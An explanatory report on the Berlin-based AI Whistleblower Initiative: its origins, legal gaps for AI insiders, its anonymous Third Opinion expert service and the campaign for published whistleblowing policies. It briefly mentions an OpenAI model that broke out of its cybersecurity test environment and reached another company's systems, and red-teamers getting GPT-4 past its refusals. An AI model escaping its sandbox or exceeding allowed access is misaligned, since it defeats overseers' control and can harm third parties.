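# The AI Whistleblower Initiative: independent support for AI company insiders

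## How the initiative began and which gaps in protection it addresses

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a small non-profit project in Berlin. It helps people inside frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models, judge and raise concerns about what they see at work. Two former technology entrepreneurs, Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, lead the project, and Nebl is in charge of technology and security. Whistleblower-Netzwerk e.V., a German charity that advises whistleblowers, hosts it. AIWI's team page, *About AIWI*, lists ten people, including three volunteers and the charity's managing director, Kosmas Zittel. AIWI runs Third Opinion, where insiders can anonymously put questions to independent experts. It also campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

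Whistleblowing means raising a concern about wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation so that someone puts it right. An insider (a current or former employee or contractor) can report internally, to a manager, a compliance officer or the board; externally, to a regulator or other authority; or publicly, through the press or a statement of their own. Most report internally first. *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), an issue of the AI Whistleblower Initiative's newsletter, cites a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figure that about 75% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in fiscal 2021 had first gone to a supervisor or to compliance staff. Those are successful whistleblowers who reported financial misconduct, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI companies.

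Insiders often don't realize that they have started whistleblowing. An engineer who takes a concern one level up after their manager dismisses it may see this as ordinary work, while the manager may already be thinking about the engineer's next performance review. Koch gave an example in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A Google employee lost their job after raising concerns about research misconduct. The employee's emails happened to contain a word, "fraud" as Koch remembered it, that later helped them get legal protection, and a friend happened to know a suitable lawyer. The case ended in a settlement.

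### Origins and change of name

Koch became interested in whistleblowing through his concern with competition between AI developers, not through employment law. He had volunteered from 2016 at the Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, then worked as a management consultant and founded a software business, which, according to AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Karl Koch*, was sold in 2023. After the release of ChatGPT, he returned to a question from his earlier research about how competing developers could cooperate on safety. Each might slow down or spend more on safety if it could trust the others to do the same. Promises that nobody can check do little to build that trust, and over many rounds of competition cooperation breaks down unless broken promises come to light. Employees are well placed to see them. In 2023, Koch and his contacts considered two remedies, tracing computing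 power and supporting whistleblowers, and chose the second.

The founders initially thought they were early, but they changed their minds after OpenAI's board briefly removed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. The research phase began in early 2024, and within months there was a concrete case at OpenAI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. On 11 May he confirmed in an online comment that refusing had put at risk equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, which the press later put at $1.7 to $2 million. Six days later the news site Vox published the terms. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or even mention that the agreement existed, and those who declined risked losing equity they had already earned. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*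 recounts that OpenAI then told former staff it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Altman apologised and denied having known about the clawback terms, but Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them.

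On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, create anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, either openly by dismissal or indirectly by sidelining. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline open since April. Google did not respond to the press.

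Koch and Nebl went public on 12 December 2024 under the name OAISIS, with Third Opinion as their first service. Their launch release, *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), calls OAISIS an independent non-profit organisation and includes an endorsement from William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer and signatory of the letter. The charity's annual report, Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Rechenschaftsbericht und Jahresabschluss 2024*, emphasises the charity's role, describing OAISIS as a project that it started on the initiative of, and together with, experts from the start-up scene. On 25 July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative announced its present name on the social network Bluesky and added that its work and values would stay the same. Neither the launch release nor that notice explains what the letters OAISIS stood for.

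AIWI dates its founding to early 2024, when its research started, most of a year before outsiders could use the project. Its interview counts are hard to reconcile. At the launch, the founders said they had talked with over 50 people in the field during roughly the past year. Koch later put the number for 2024 at well over 100 governance researchers and company insiders. When the podcast's host described them as a hundred insiders, Koch corrected this to 170 "governance researchers and some insiders". The last two figures are compatible, but the first is half the size of the second and covers nearly the same months. None of the three shows how many of the people worked at an AI company.

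### What insiders told AIWI

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, gives AIWI money and volunteer time, and has a personal reason for doing so. In late 2022 he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, as one of perhaps two dozen outside "red-teamers" who probed the model for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI staff told the group to expect one version to refuse harmful requests, but the testers easily got it to comply. Labenz could not tell how much this mattered and got no answers from the company. Friends in AI safety thought his concern was reasonable, and one suggested going to the board. Soon after he did, OpenAI removed him from the programme, saying he had talked to outsiders. This is one side's account, but it shows the problem AIWI set out to address, since Labenz had nobody he could safely ask whether his concern was serious.

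AIWI's survey of insiders suggests that the difficulty is common. About half of respondents had low confidence in their ability to assess risks. None was confident that a government body would understand a report and act on it. Over 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers. Koch also reported that 55% worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know about it, and that the vast majority had received no training on it.

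Koch's team distributed the survey through a separate anonymous link for each company, using its own network and direct contact, and later added a public call for responses. Koch presented the results as percentages without giving the number of respondents, which makes a figure like 100% hard to interpret. If ten people drawn at random all agree, the true share among their colleagues could still be as low as about 70%; with a hundred people, the lower limit is about 97%. The respondents were also not a random sample. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's questionnaire are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the survey may well overstate distrust of regulators. The finding on support organisations is biased in the other direction, since people AIWI reached through its own network ought to know more about such groups than their colleagues do. That makes it the most believable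 of the results. The survey shows that these doubts exist inside frontier companies, but it cannot show how common they are or support a comparison between firms.

A newer survey, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative developed with Coventry University, is more careful. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the university's ethics board approved it. To screen out impostors, the team uses controlled entry links, trivia that only staff would know, and a search for contradictory answers. On the survey page, the team promises "no metadata collection" but later says it monitors metadata on how people complete the form. This small inconsistency needs fixing, since insiders who worry about being identified are likely to notice it. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

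### Dangers that break no law

An insider who does decide to speak may also lack legal protection, because most American whistleblower law covers people who report a breach of law, and much of what worries AI staff is legal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies. It forbids retaliation against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, to the government or within the company, but it does not protect workers who report a serious danger that breaks no law or regulation.

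In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical company whose own testers find that its new model can, with some manipulation, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. A creative prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold argue that until then it is so unclear whether the company broke the law that an employee fired for confidentially telling a government agency might have no legal remedy.

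Existing laws fill part of this gap. New York's whistleblower statute covers dangers to public health and safety as well as legal violations. A false public statement about safety may amount to securities fraud, which would bring in the SEC and its awards of 10 to 30% of the money it collects in larger cases. The law firm Debevoise, which advises employers, warns companies that staff who lose their jobs after complaining of weak AI safeguards may already be able to sue under California or New York law. But Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that SEC whistleblower awards fell steeply to $60 million in fiscal 2025, and that the agency now gives less priority to pursuing companies that obstruct whistleblowers. Insiders who need a specialist lawyer to find out whether any of these protections apply are in a weak position when they have to decide whether to speak up.

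California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects disclosures about catastrophic risk, but only when they are made through routes the statute specifies. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who has seen one alarming test result would find that threshold hard to meet.

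The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. PwC Deutschland's *EU-Kommission veröffentlicht Whistleblower-Tool für KI-Gesetz* (2025) reported that the European Commission had already opened a confidential tool in November 2025, through which people can report suspected breaches directly to its AI Office in any official EU language. Koch had pressed for a central channel of this kind because the default was a separate office in each member state, which he thought had worked badly even for accounting fraud. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Engagement and Advocacy* describes the project as a contributing stakeholder that supplied expertise while the Commission drafted the policy. European law is more generous than American law in protecting some disclosures to the public, for example when the authorities fail to respond in time. But it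 generally protects only reports about breaches of the law. Whistleblower-Netzwerk has criticised Germany's 2023 whistleblower statute for leaving out serious wrongdoing that is legal, a gap the Californian code shares.

A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is meant to close that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or a security weakness that could let outsiders steal a company's models, even if no one has broken a law. No contract could waive these rights, and an employee who won a retaliation case could get the job back with double back pay. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which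 Congress treats as must-pass. Congress had not passed the original bill by 20 August 2026. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

### What AIWI asks of legislators

AIWI supports the federal bill and wants further protections. In August 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) defended the bill's central standard. It points out that federal employees have been protected for decades when they report "substantial and specific" dangers, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. It also cites a case from the same year in which an OpenAI model under cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned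 the government.

A July 2026 guide by Koch and Abra Ganz, who works on AI policy at the organisation Pour Demain, gives a fuller list. Much of it is standard whistleblower law, and the parts specific to AI follow from how the industry employs people. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, around half of it in equity, so a remedy that restores only salary would still leave employees at risk of losing much of their pay. Foreign staff can lose their visas along with their jobs, so the guide recommends temporary permission to stay. Ganz and Koch would extend protection to outside evaluators and to people whose ordinary job is to find problems, because an employer can otherwise argue that a red-teamer who reported a danger was merely doing the work. They also want agencies that receive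 reports to have access to technical experts, which would address the unanimous doubt in AIWI's survey in a way that a ban on retaliation cannot.

The guide's proposals are also meant to make retaliation easier to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders cannot verify either account. Courts would presume retaliation whenever a company dismissed or disciplined someone within 90 days of a protected report, and companies would need clear and convincing evidence to rebut a claim. Fines would rise with revenue, and individual managers who retaliated could face criminal charges.

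The main argument against such laws concerns trade secrets. If the protection is too broad, a disgruntled employee could give a competitor the company's most valuable technical knowledge and present this as a warning. Bullock and Arnold take this concern seriously but think the federal bill addresses it, because it protects only reports made inside the company or to appropriate government officials. They add that the bill places almost no burden on companies, which only have to refrain from retaliating. That is true of the bill but less convincing for AIWI's longer list, because a 90-day presumption gives someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work a reason to file a report first, and criminal liability could make managers afraid to discipline anyone who has ever complained. Debevoise raises the milder objection, on employers' behalf, that a whistleblower may have a valid concern and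 still not know what other considerations the company was weighing.

Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects whistleblowers who go public in cases of grave danger or persistent inaction, but they do not recommend this protection for the United States, where it would be unprecedented. This is a sensible concession if the aim is to get a bill through Congress, but it means that AIWI's proposals would do little to protect the freedom to criticise a former employer in public, which Kokotajlo risked his equity to keep.

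The federal bill would also leave an insider to decide alone whether a danger is substantial and specific. It requires only a reasonable belief, so an employee who made an honest and reasonable mistake would still be protected. But about half of AIWI's respondents had little confidence in their ability to assess risks, and the bill would not cover an employee who took confidential information to a watchdog group, including AIWI, for help in assessing the danger.

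## How the Third Opinion consultation service works

An engineer who suspects that a safety test is inadequate would normally ask someone who knows more about such tests. At a frontier AI company, most of those people are colleagues, and a confidentiality agreement usually forbids describing the test to anyone else. The engineer may then be unable to find out whether the suspicion is right. Insiders may also be afraid to contact outsiders at all. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026), three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI warned that their dismissals could deter staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts.

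Third Opinion is a free service for people in this position. They can ask a general question without revealing confidential information or naming their employer. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that his team developed it with one of the 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers.

According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the service only helps people understand whether what they see is cause for concern, and AIWI does not regard it as a whistleblowing channel. AIWI does not investigate the company or pass the matter to an authority, users need not act on the answers, and experts must never advise them to break a contract. AIWI argues that companies benefit too, because an insider who learns that a practice is harmless has less reason to leak it. A drawback of this narrow scope is that asking a general question probably does not count as a report protected by whistleblower law, though it probably does not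 break a confidentiality agreement either.

### From a concern to an answer

AIWI asks users to check four things before they submit a question. The question should relate to the development or deployment of frontier AI models, and it should stem from a concern that the user's organisation is acting, or may later act, against the public interest. The concern should not yet be public, and the user should be worried about approaching experts directly. People who are unsure whether they qualify can submit anyway. Questions can cover subjects such as red-team findings that nobody follows up, automated AI research without oversight, lobbying, and exit agreements.

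The user then has to turn the concern into a question that contains no confidential or personal information. AIWI suggests considering whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could work out where it came from. Its templates cover questions about where a threshold lies, what other companies do, or how worrying a behaviour would be in a given context. In the OpenAI exit-agreement dispute, for example, an employee could have asked which non-disparagement terms are standard and which might be illegal.

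Users submit the question through Tor, a network that hides their internet address from the receiving website by passing traffic through a chain of relays. The form runs on GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms and non-profits use to receive anonymous reports. AIWI hosts its own copy on a server in Germany. The user gets a code for logging back in, which GlobaLeaks' *Application security* describes as a random 16-digit number that resembles a phone number and is therefore easier to hide. AIWI stores no email addresses and cannot send notifications, so it tells users to log in every day or two.

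Next, the team arranges a call through anonymous calling software to refine the question and discuss suitable experts. The team tells callers to leave the camera off and not to give their real names. A voice can still identify someone, so the call requires more trust than the written form.

AIWI recruits experts for each question rather than keeping a standing panel that covers every subject, and users can suggest people whose work they know. The experts must have no meaningful involvement with an organisation related to the user's own. This is hard to guarantee, because users only have to say what type of organisation they work for. If AIWI does not know the employer, it cannot rule out that an academic it approaches advises that company. By default, AIWI does not tell users who the experts are, but users can refuse to have their question sent to anyone whose identity they do not know. If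 an expert agrees to be named, users can check for conflicts themselves.

Before receiving the question, each expert must accept terms that forbid sharing it, the answers, or the fact that it came through Third Opinion. Experts may let the question inform their own research if they do not disclose where the idea came from. AIWI says a stricter rule would be unworkable because a suitable expert is probably already working on a related problem. A user could hardly enforce these terms without giving up anonymity, so in practice enforcement depends on AIWI.

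If there is time and everyone agrees, the experts can also take part in a Delphi round. RAND, the American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to find out whether experts agree. Participants answer separately, see the group's results and then reconsider their answers. In the version the European Commission describes, experts whose answers lie outside the middle of the group have to justify them. This could help an insider distinguish a real dispute in the field from one expert's unusual opinion.

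AIWI passes the answers back through the GlobaLeaks form and relays follow-up questions. It does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. When the user is satisfied, the process ends or AIWI refers them to an organisation that can hear the confidential details. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity, or earlier on request.

AIWI illustrates the process with a fictional employee, Tom, who works at "Omega AI Labs". Tom notices that the company does not publish its model evaluations, which are tests of what its models can do and how they behave. He thinks this may be inadequate for a company of its size, but he wonders whether he is overreacting and does not want outsiders to learn of the practice. He uses a browser with a Tor mode on his own computer to ask whether his lab should publish its evaluations. When he logs in two days later, AIWI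 offers him a call.

In the call, Tom and the team replace his question with three better ones: what a lab should consider when deciding whether to publish tests of its models' capabilities, when it should publish or withhold them, and what leading labs have done publicly. Tom suggests two researchers, AIWI adds a third, and the team collects their answers over about three weeks. Tom then applies the answers to facts that only he knows and uses them to persuade his own team to change its policy.

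Tom's case is easy because outsiders can usually see whether a company publishes its evaluations, many employees could have asked the question, and his team is willing to listen. His three-week wait does pose a practical problem, since AIWI deletes conversations after 21 days of inactivity. Users can avoid losing the exchange by logging in while the experts are working.

### What the safeguards protect against

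Tor hides the user's internet address from AIWI, and therefore from anyone who later obtains AIWI's records. *The AI insider's OpSec & Privacy Toolkit*, from AIWI, warns that an internet provider can still see that someone is using Tor unless they connect through a special entry point called a bridge. AIWI advises against using work computers and recommends a public network that the user does not regularly visit. It has also supplied specially configured devices to people at risk.

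Encryption protects the stored questions in two ways. Disk encryption makes a stolen or confiscated drive unreadable if the machine is switched off, but it does little to protect a machine that is running and unlocked. GlobaLeaks also encrypts each submission separately. Its *Encryption protocol* says that each user and each report is assigned keys, so that only the person who submitted a report and its intended recipients can read it. This stops an intruder who copies the database from simply reading the questions. AIWI's staff can still read them because they are the intended recipients.

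The 16-digit login code has 10 quadrillion possible combinations. An attacker making a thousand guesses a second would need about 160,000 years to try half of them, and GlobaLeaks slows down repeated failed logins. Guessing is a much smaller risk than a user leaving the code where someone else can find it.

AIWI uses dedicated servers instead of shared virtual machines, where several customers' systems run on one physical computer. This protects against flaws such as Meltdown and Spectre, which could let one program read another's data on the same processor. Staff open submissions on computers running Qubes, an operating system that divides a machine into isolated compartments, so a malicious file that infects one should not reach the others. Deleting data also limits how much a hacker, a careless employee or a court could expose at any one time.

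These are serious precautions for such a small project, and AIWI says it cannot guarantee anonymity. GlobaLeaks has a policy of commissioning outside security audits and publishing the reports, which gives users some independent evidence about the software. These audits might not catch a mistake in how AIWI set up its server. GlobaLeaks also lists threats that remain even when the software works, including browser history, malware on the user's device, wrong deletion settings, human negligence and advanced analysis of network traffic.

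### Where the design can fail

A court could order AIWI to hand over a conversation that has not yet been deleted. When the founders launched the service, they gave this as a reason for users not to submit confidential or personal information. The server is in Germany, but AIWI gives a London address in the privacy notice for a 2026 webinar, so a company might also seek an order from the English courts. If the user followed the instructions, the records should contain no name, email address or internet address, so the risk would come from what the user wrote in the question.

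Legal privilege would offer stronger protection, but AIWI cannot provide it. Privilege generally prevents a court from forcing a client or lawyer to disclose confidential communications about legal advice. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, warns that even a conversation about which organisation to approach could come out in later legal proceedings. A lawyer can consult technical experts under privilege, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, which strongly recommends legal advice even for people who are "just exploring". AIWI's homepage nevertheless lists the expert consultation first and the lawyers third. That order is reasonable for a general question like Tom's. Someone who cannot explain their concern without confidential details should see a lawyer first. The lawyer can then put a question to Third Opinion, which also accepts requests from attorneys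 and journalists.

The hardest problem is wording the question. AIWI's toolkit warns that a detail known to few people can point to them even when the file carries no name. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies each employ 400 people who might plausibly ask about evaluations.

| What the question reveals | People who could have asked it | Chance of guessing the right person |
|---|---:|---:|
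| Only that the topic is publishing evaluations | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Also which company is involved | 400 | 0.25% |
| Also the type of test, on which one in ten of them works | 40 | 2.5% |
| Also an unpublished result, which one in five of those has seen | 8 | 12.5% |

If only two of the eight people objected to the result in a meeting, their manager has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. An employer that suspects its own staff also only has to consider 400 people rather than 2,000, so leaving out the company's name protects less than it seems to.

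A very general question, by contrast, leaves out facts the expert needs. Suppose the right answer depends on whether the test found a dangerous capability, whether publication would help others reproduce it, and whether an outside body has checked the result. An expert who knows none of these facts can only say that it depends. But if each fact independently applies to half of the 400 employees, a question that states all three could have come from only 50 of them.

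Tom's revised question avoids much of this trade-off. He asks how each circumstance would change the answer, so he can get advice on all eight situations and privately pick out his own, while the number of people who could have asked stays at 400. This works when experts can foresee which facts matter, but it works badly for a new danger that only a handful of insiders have seen, because outsiders may not know which circumstances to discuss and any useful description may identify the person asking. AIWI's comparisons with other labs also rely only on public information, which is scarcest for practices that companies keep secret. So the service is probably most useful for questions about established norms and least useful for the new discoveries that might matter most.

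Because writing style can also identify an author, AIWI recommends rewording questions with an open-source language model that runs on the user's own computer. Online chatbots carry a further risk. In The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI*, the employment lawyer Dave Jochnowitz warns that clients who use AI tools to write up their cases may face legal repercussions.

### What follows a consultation

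Insiders who are still worried can contact the organisations in the Contact Hub, whether or not they have used Third Opinion. AIWI lists seven. Most are in the United States, while Protect covers the United Kingdom and AIWI's host organisation covers Germany. Most charge nothing. The Government Accountability Project offers greatly reduced rates and some free representation, while Whistleblower Aid takes a small share of any SEC award. Few have their own AI specialists. With the user's agreement, AIWI can introduce the experts from the consultation to the lawyers, so that the lawyers can discuss the confidential facts with the experts under privilege.

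Capacity may be a constraint. The Signals Network's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) records that the organisation supported 79 people that year across all fields, and that requests for its help more than tripled. The Signals Network is one of three organisations behind the "AI Whistleblower Defense Grants", together with Psst, a non-profit that supports technology and government workers, and LASST, which focuses on AI safety cases. These three organisations pay the grants and decide who gets them, while AIWI only helps people find the grants.

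AIWI puts common legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000. All three funders offer free legal advice under privilege and can cover costs before or after they arise. LASST pays only legal expenses and handles only American legal issues. Psst and The Signals Network work internationally and can also pay for mental health care, security and living expenses during proceedings, although The Signals Network does not normally cover living costs over the long term. None supports disclosures of illegally obtained information, and AIWI lists no maximum grant or total budget for any of them.

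### Psst's Safe and the missing figures on use

Psst also runs an online "Safe", which helps insiders find out whether colleagues share a concern, whereas Third Opinion helps them find out whether it is sound. Workers confidentially describe what they have seen and can tag it by company, department and type of concern. They can ask for a lawyer at once or, as Psst explains, leave the description encrypted until its lawyers find another deposit with matching tags. They can also store a private, dated record for later. The Safe can hold the specific facts that Third Opinion tells users to leave out, and legal privilege covers those facts once a depositor seeks advice. But TIME noted that a lawyer has access to the decryption key, so an opponent could sue to obtain it. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built prototypes that would reduce this dependence on one keyholder. The lab's *Identity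 Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes splitting each encrypted report among independent servers, which release the pieces only when enough matching reports have arrived. Matching also needs a second person to come forward, which may never happen if only a few people know about a problem.

Psst reported receiving about 100 requests for support in its first year, including submissions to the Safe from 55 employees, and finding at least one match, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. AIWI has published no comparable figures for Third Opinion, so outsiders cannot tell how many people have used it, how long they waited or whether the answers changed what they did. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* counts 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety, but these are disclosures AIWI tracked, not consultations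 it handled.

AIWI's survey of insiders suggests a need for expert opinions. However, most people who approached Psst wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, which gives some reason for caution. AIWI could publish a yearly count of questions and answers without revealing what anyone asked.

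## The campaign for published whistleblowing policies and the companies' responses

Most insiders who raise a concern do so inside their company, where AIWI has no role. How they fare then depends partly on the company's whistleblowing policy, the written rules on who may report what, who investigates, and how the company protects people who report. On 30 July 2025, at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill, AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign to get AI companies to publish these rules. More than 30 organisations and experts backed it. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Transparency International and the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group.

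AIWI examined six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. All six had disclosed that they had a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy, in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements.

### What the levels measure

AIWI's campaign web page, *AI Companies*, distinguishes three levels of disclosure. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy, perhaps with a general promise not to retaliate and a hotline number. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, in enough detail for an outsider to see who and what it covers, how investigations work, and how long they take. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, retaliation complaints, and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company. AIWI wants every company to reach at least Level 1 and aim for Level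 2.

The levels measure openness, not quality. A company could reach Level 1 with a poor policy, or Level 2 with figures showing that its whistleblowers were dissatisfied and suffered retaliation.

AIWI also applies Level 1 loosely. Its description of the level gives feedback timelines, an appeal process and a clear statement that the policy gives individuals enforceable rights as examples of what a policy should include. AIWI gave OpenAI a "Yes" for a three-page policy that, by AIWI's own later assessment, promised whistleblowers no feedback and left it unclear whether they could enforce anything. Because the listed items are only examples, the rating does not contradict the description, but a reader could easily assume that a "Yes" means the policy includes all of them.

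Level 2 has precedent at other companies. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, most of them in their annual reports. None of the six AI companies published such statistics when the campaign began.

### Whether publication helps insiders

AIWI argues that when companies publish their whistleblowing policies, outsiders can find gaps in them, job applicants can compare employers, and legislators can see what the law needs to add. It also argues that publication does companies little harm, because the policies describe procedures and contain no trade secrets.

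The research the campaign cites is less direct evidence for publishing policies. A 2020 George Washington University study covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms, and found that firms with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. In an EQS survey of over 1,200 companies, a third of those that had lost money through misconduct uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their whistleblowing channels. Both findings support having a channel that people use, but neither study tested whether publishing the policy makes people more likely to use the channel or leads the company to improve the policy.

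A better argument, based on insiders' accounts, is that employees can read a public policy at home without the company noticing, and can show it to a lawyer. One respondent to AIWI's survey did not know their company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing.

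AIWI also advises insiders to see a lawyer before making a high-stakes report inside the company. It gave two reasons in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), its January review of OpenAI's policy. A promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable because American technology companies typically reserve the right to dismiss staff at will, and company lawyers who receive a complaint have to act in the company's interest. The National Whistleblower Center backs the campaign but generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels.

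AIWI's campaign for published policies is consistent with advising insiders to be wary of the channels those policies describe. The campaign is about what companies owe their whole workforce, while the legal advice is for one person who has to decide now, under whatever policy exists. Publication also makes the advice more useful, since a lawyer can check which promises bind the company before the client reveals anything to it. AIWI explicitly does not treat publication as proof that a channel is safe.

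### What the SEC and retaliation figures can support

To support its warning, AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. A month earlier, AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) had put the share at 95% and said the SEC had documented the cases. The two figures cover different sets of cases, and AIWI does not explain how they relate.

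Neither figure shows that internal reporting is riskier, because most whistleblowers report internally. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 whistleblowers suffer retaliation, and 90 of them had reported internally. If 750 of the 1,000 reported internally, their risk is 12%, against 4% for everyone else. If 900 did, the risk is 10% for both groups. If 950 did, the risk is about 9.5% for internal reporters and 20% for the others.

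The case that internal reporting is especially dangerous depends on what share of all whistleblowers report internally, which the SEC's figure of three quarters does not measure. The SEC pays awards only to people who bring it information, so everyone in that figure went outside the company. It leaves out employees who told a manager about a problem and saw it fixed. The true share is therefore probably higher than three quarters, and AIWI expects it to be at least that high in AI. The higher the share, the weaker the case. Many people also report internally and then externally, and a count of retaliation cases does not show which step provoked the employer.

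There are better reasons than the 90% figure to see a lawyer before reporting internally. Someone who complains to a manager has identified themselves to the employer, whereas an agency may be able to keep a source confidential. The US Supreme Court has also held, in *Digital Realty*, that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank financial reform law do not protect people who report internally but not to the SEC.

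### A legal threat and a partial policy

One AI company initially responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, Koch said in Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, although AIWI had offered the company support both before and after the launch. Transformer reported that AIWI had been asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. The Information also mentioned the letter and said some other companies had been supportive.

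Koch declined to name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it privately. That may be good negotiating, but it means the company's employees cannot take the letter into account when deciding whether to trust their employer, even though AIWI tells insiders to look first at how their employer has treated people who raised concerns. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the company had a legitimate legal complaint.

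Anthropic was more forthcoming, and in December 2025 it became the second of the six to publish a policy. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from more capable models. Unpublished internal policies cover breaches of law and other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through software from the compliance company NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. An insider who distrusts the leadership as a whole may not be reassured that a complaint about one senior executive goes to another.

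AIWI welcomed Anthropic's commitment to monitor its whistleblowing system and have it reviewed internally and externally, the first such commitment from a frontier AI company. Anthropic would reach Level 2 if it published the results. AIWI's questions included how the published policy relates to the unpublished ones and on what legal basis Anthropic considers internal reports protected.

Anthropic revised the policy in early 2026, adding reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It confirmed to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it still keeps its broader whistleblowing policy internal. An employee who is unsure whether a problem breaches the scaling policy, breaks the law or does neither therefore still has to consult the internal policy to compare the rules.

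### OpenAI's longer policy

OpenAI's original policy gave a large role in handling complaints to its legal team, which defends the company. AIWI and a group of outside experts called this a conflict of interest and sent OpenAI's leadership 13 recommendations. The group included Wim Vandekerckhove, who led the work on the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems, and Jennifer Gibson of Psst.

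On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page whistleblowing policy with a thirteen-page version. In a preliminary review, AIWI found that the new version fully or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI did not separate full from partial improvements, so the total does not show how many recommendations OpenAI fully met. AIWI praised the central role for the compliance team, the separate category for AI safety concerns, and the deadlines for replying to whistleblowers.

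The policy commits OpenAI to less on safety concerns than this summary implies. For misconduct reports, OpenAI (2026) aims to send an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for AI safety concerns. The compliance team discusses a safety concern with experts, and may then pass it to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI states that this is not "a formal investigation". AIWI's preliminary review does not distinguish between the two procedures.

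The difference could matter a great deal to an insider. OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, its public rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern, whereas an intentional breach of its AI safety policies counts as misconduct. An employee who sees a team skip a required test may therefore get a formal investigation only if the team skipped it on purpose, which is often the hardest thing for the employee to know. OpenAI reasonably argues that experts can disagree in good faith about safety, and that an investigator looking for a guilty party may be the wrong person to settle such a dispute. But this does not explain why a safety concern should have no deadline for a reply.

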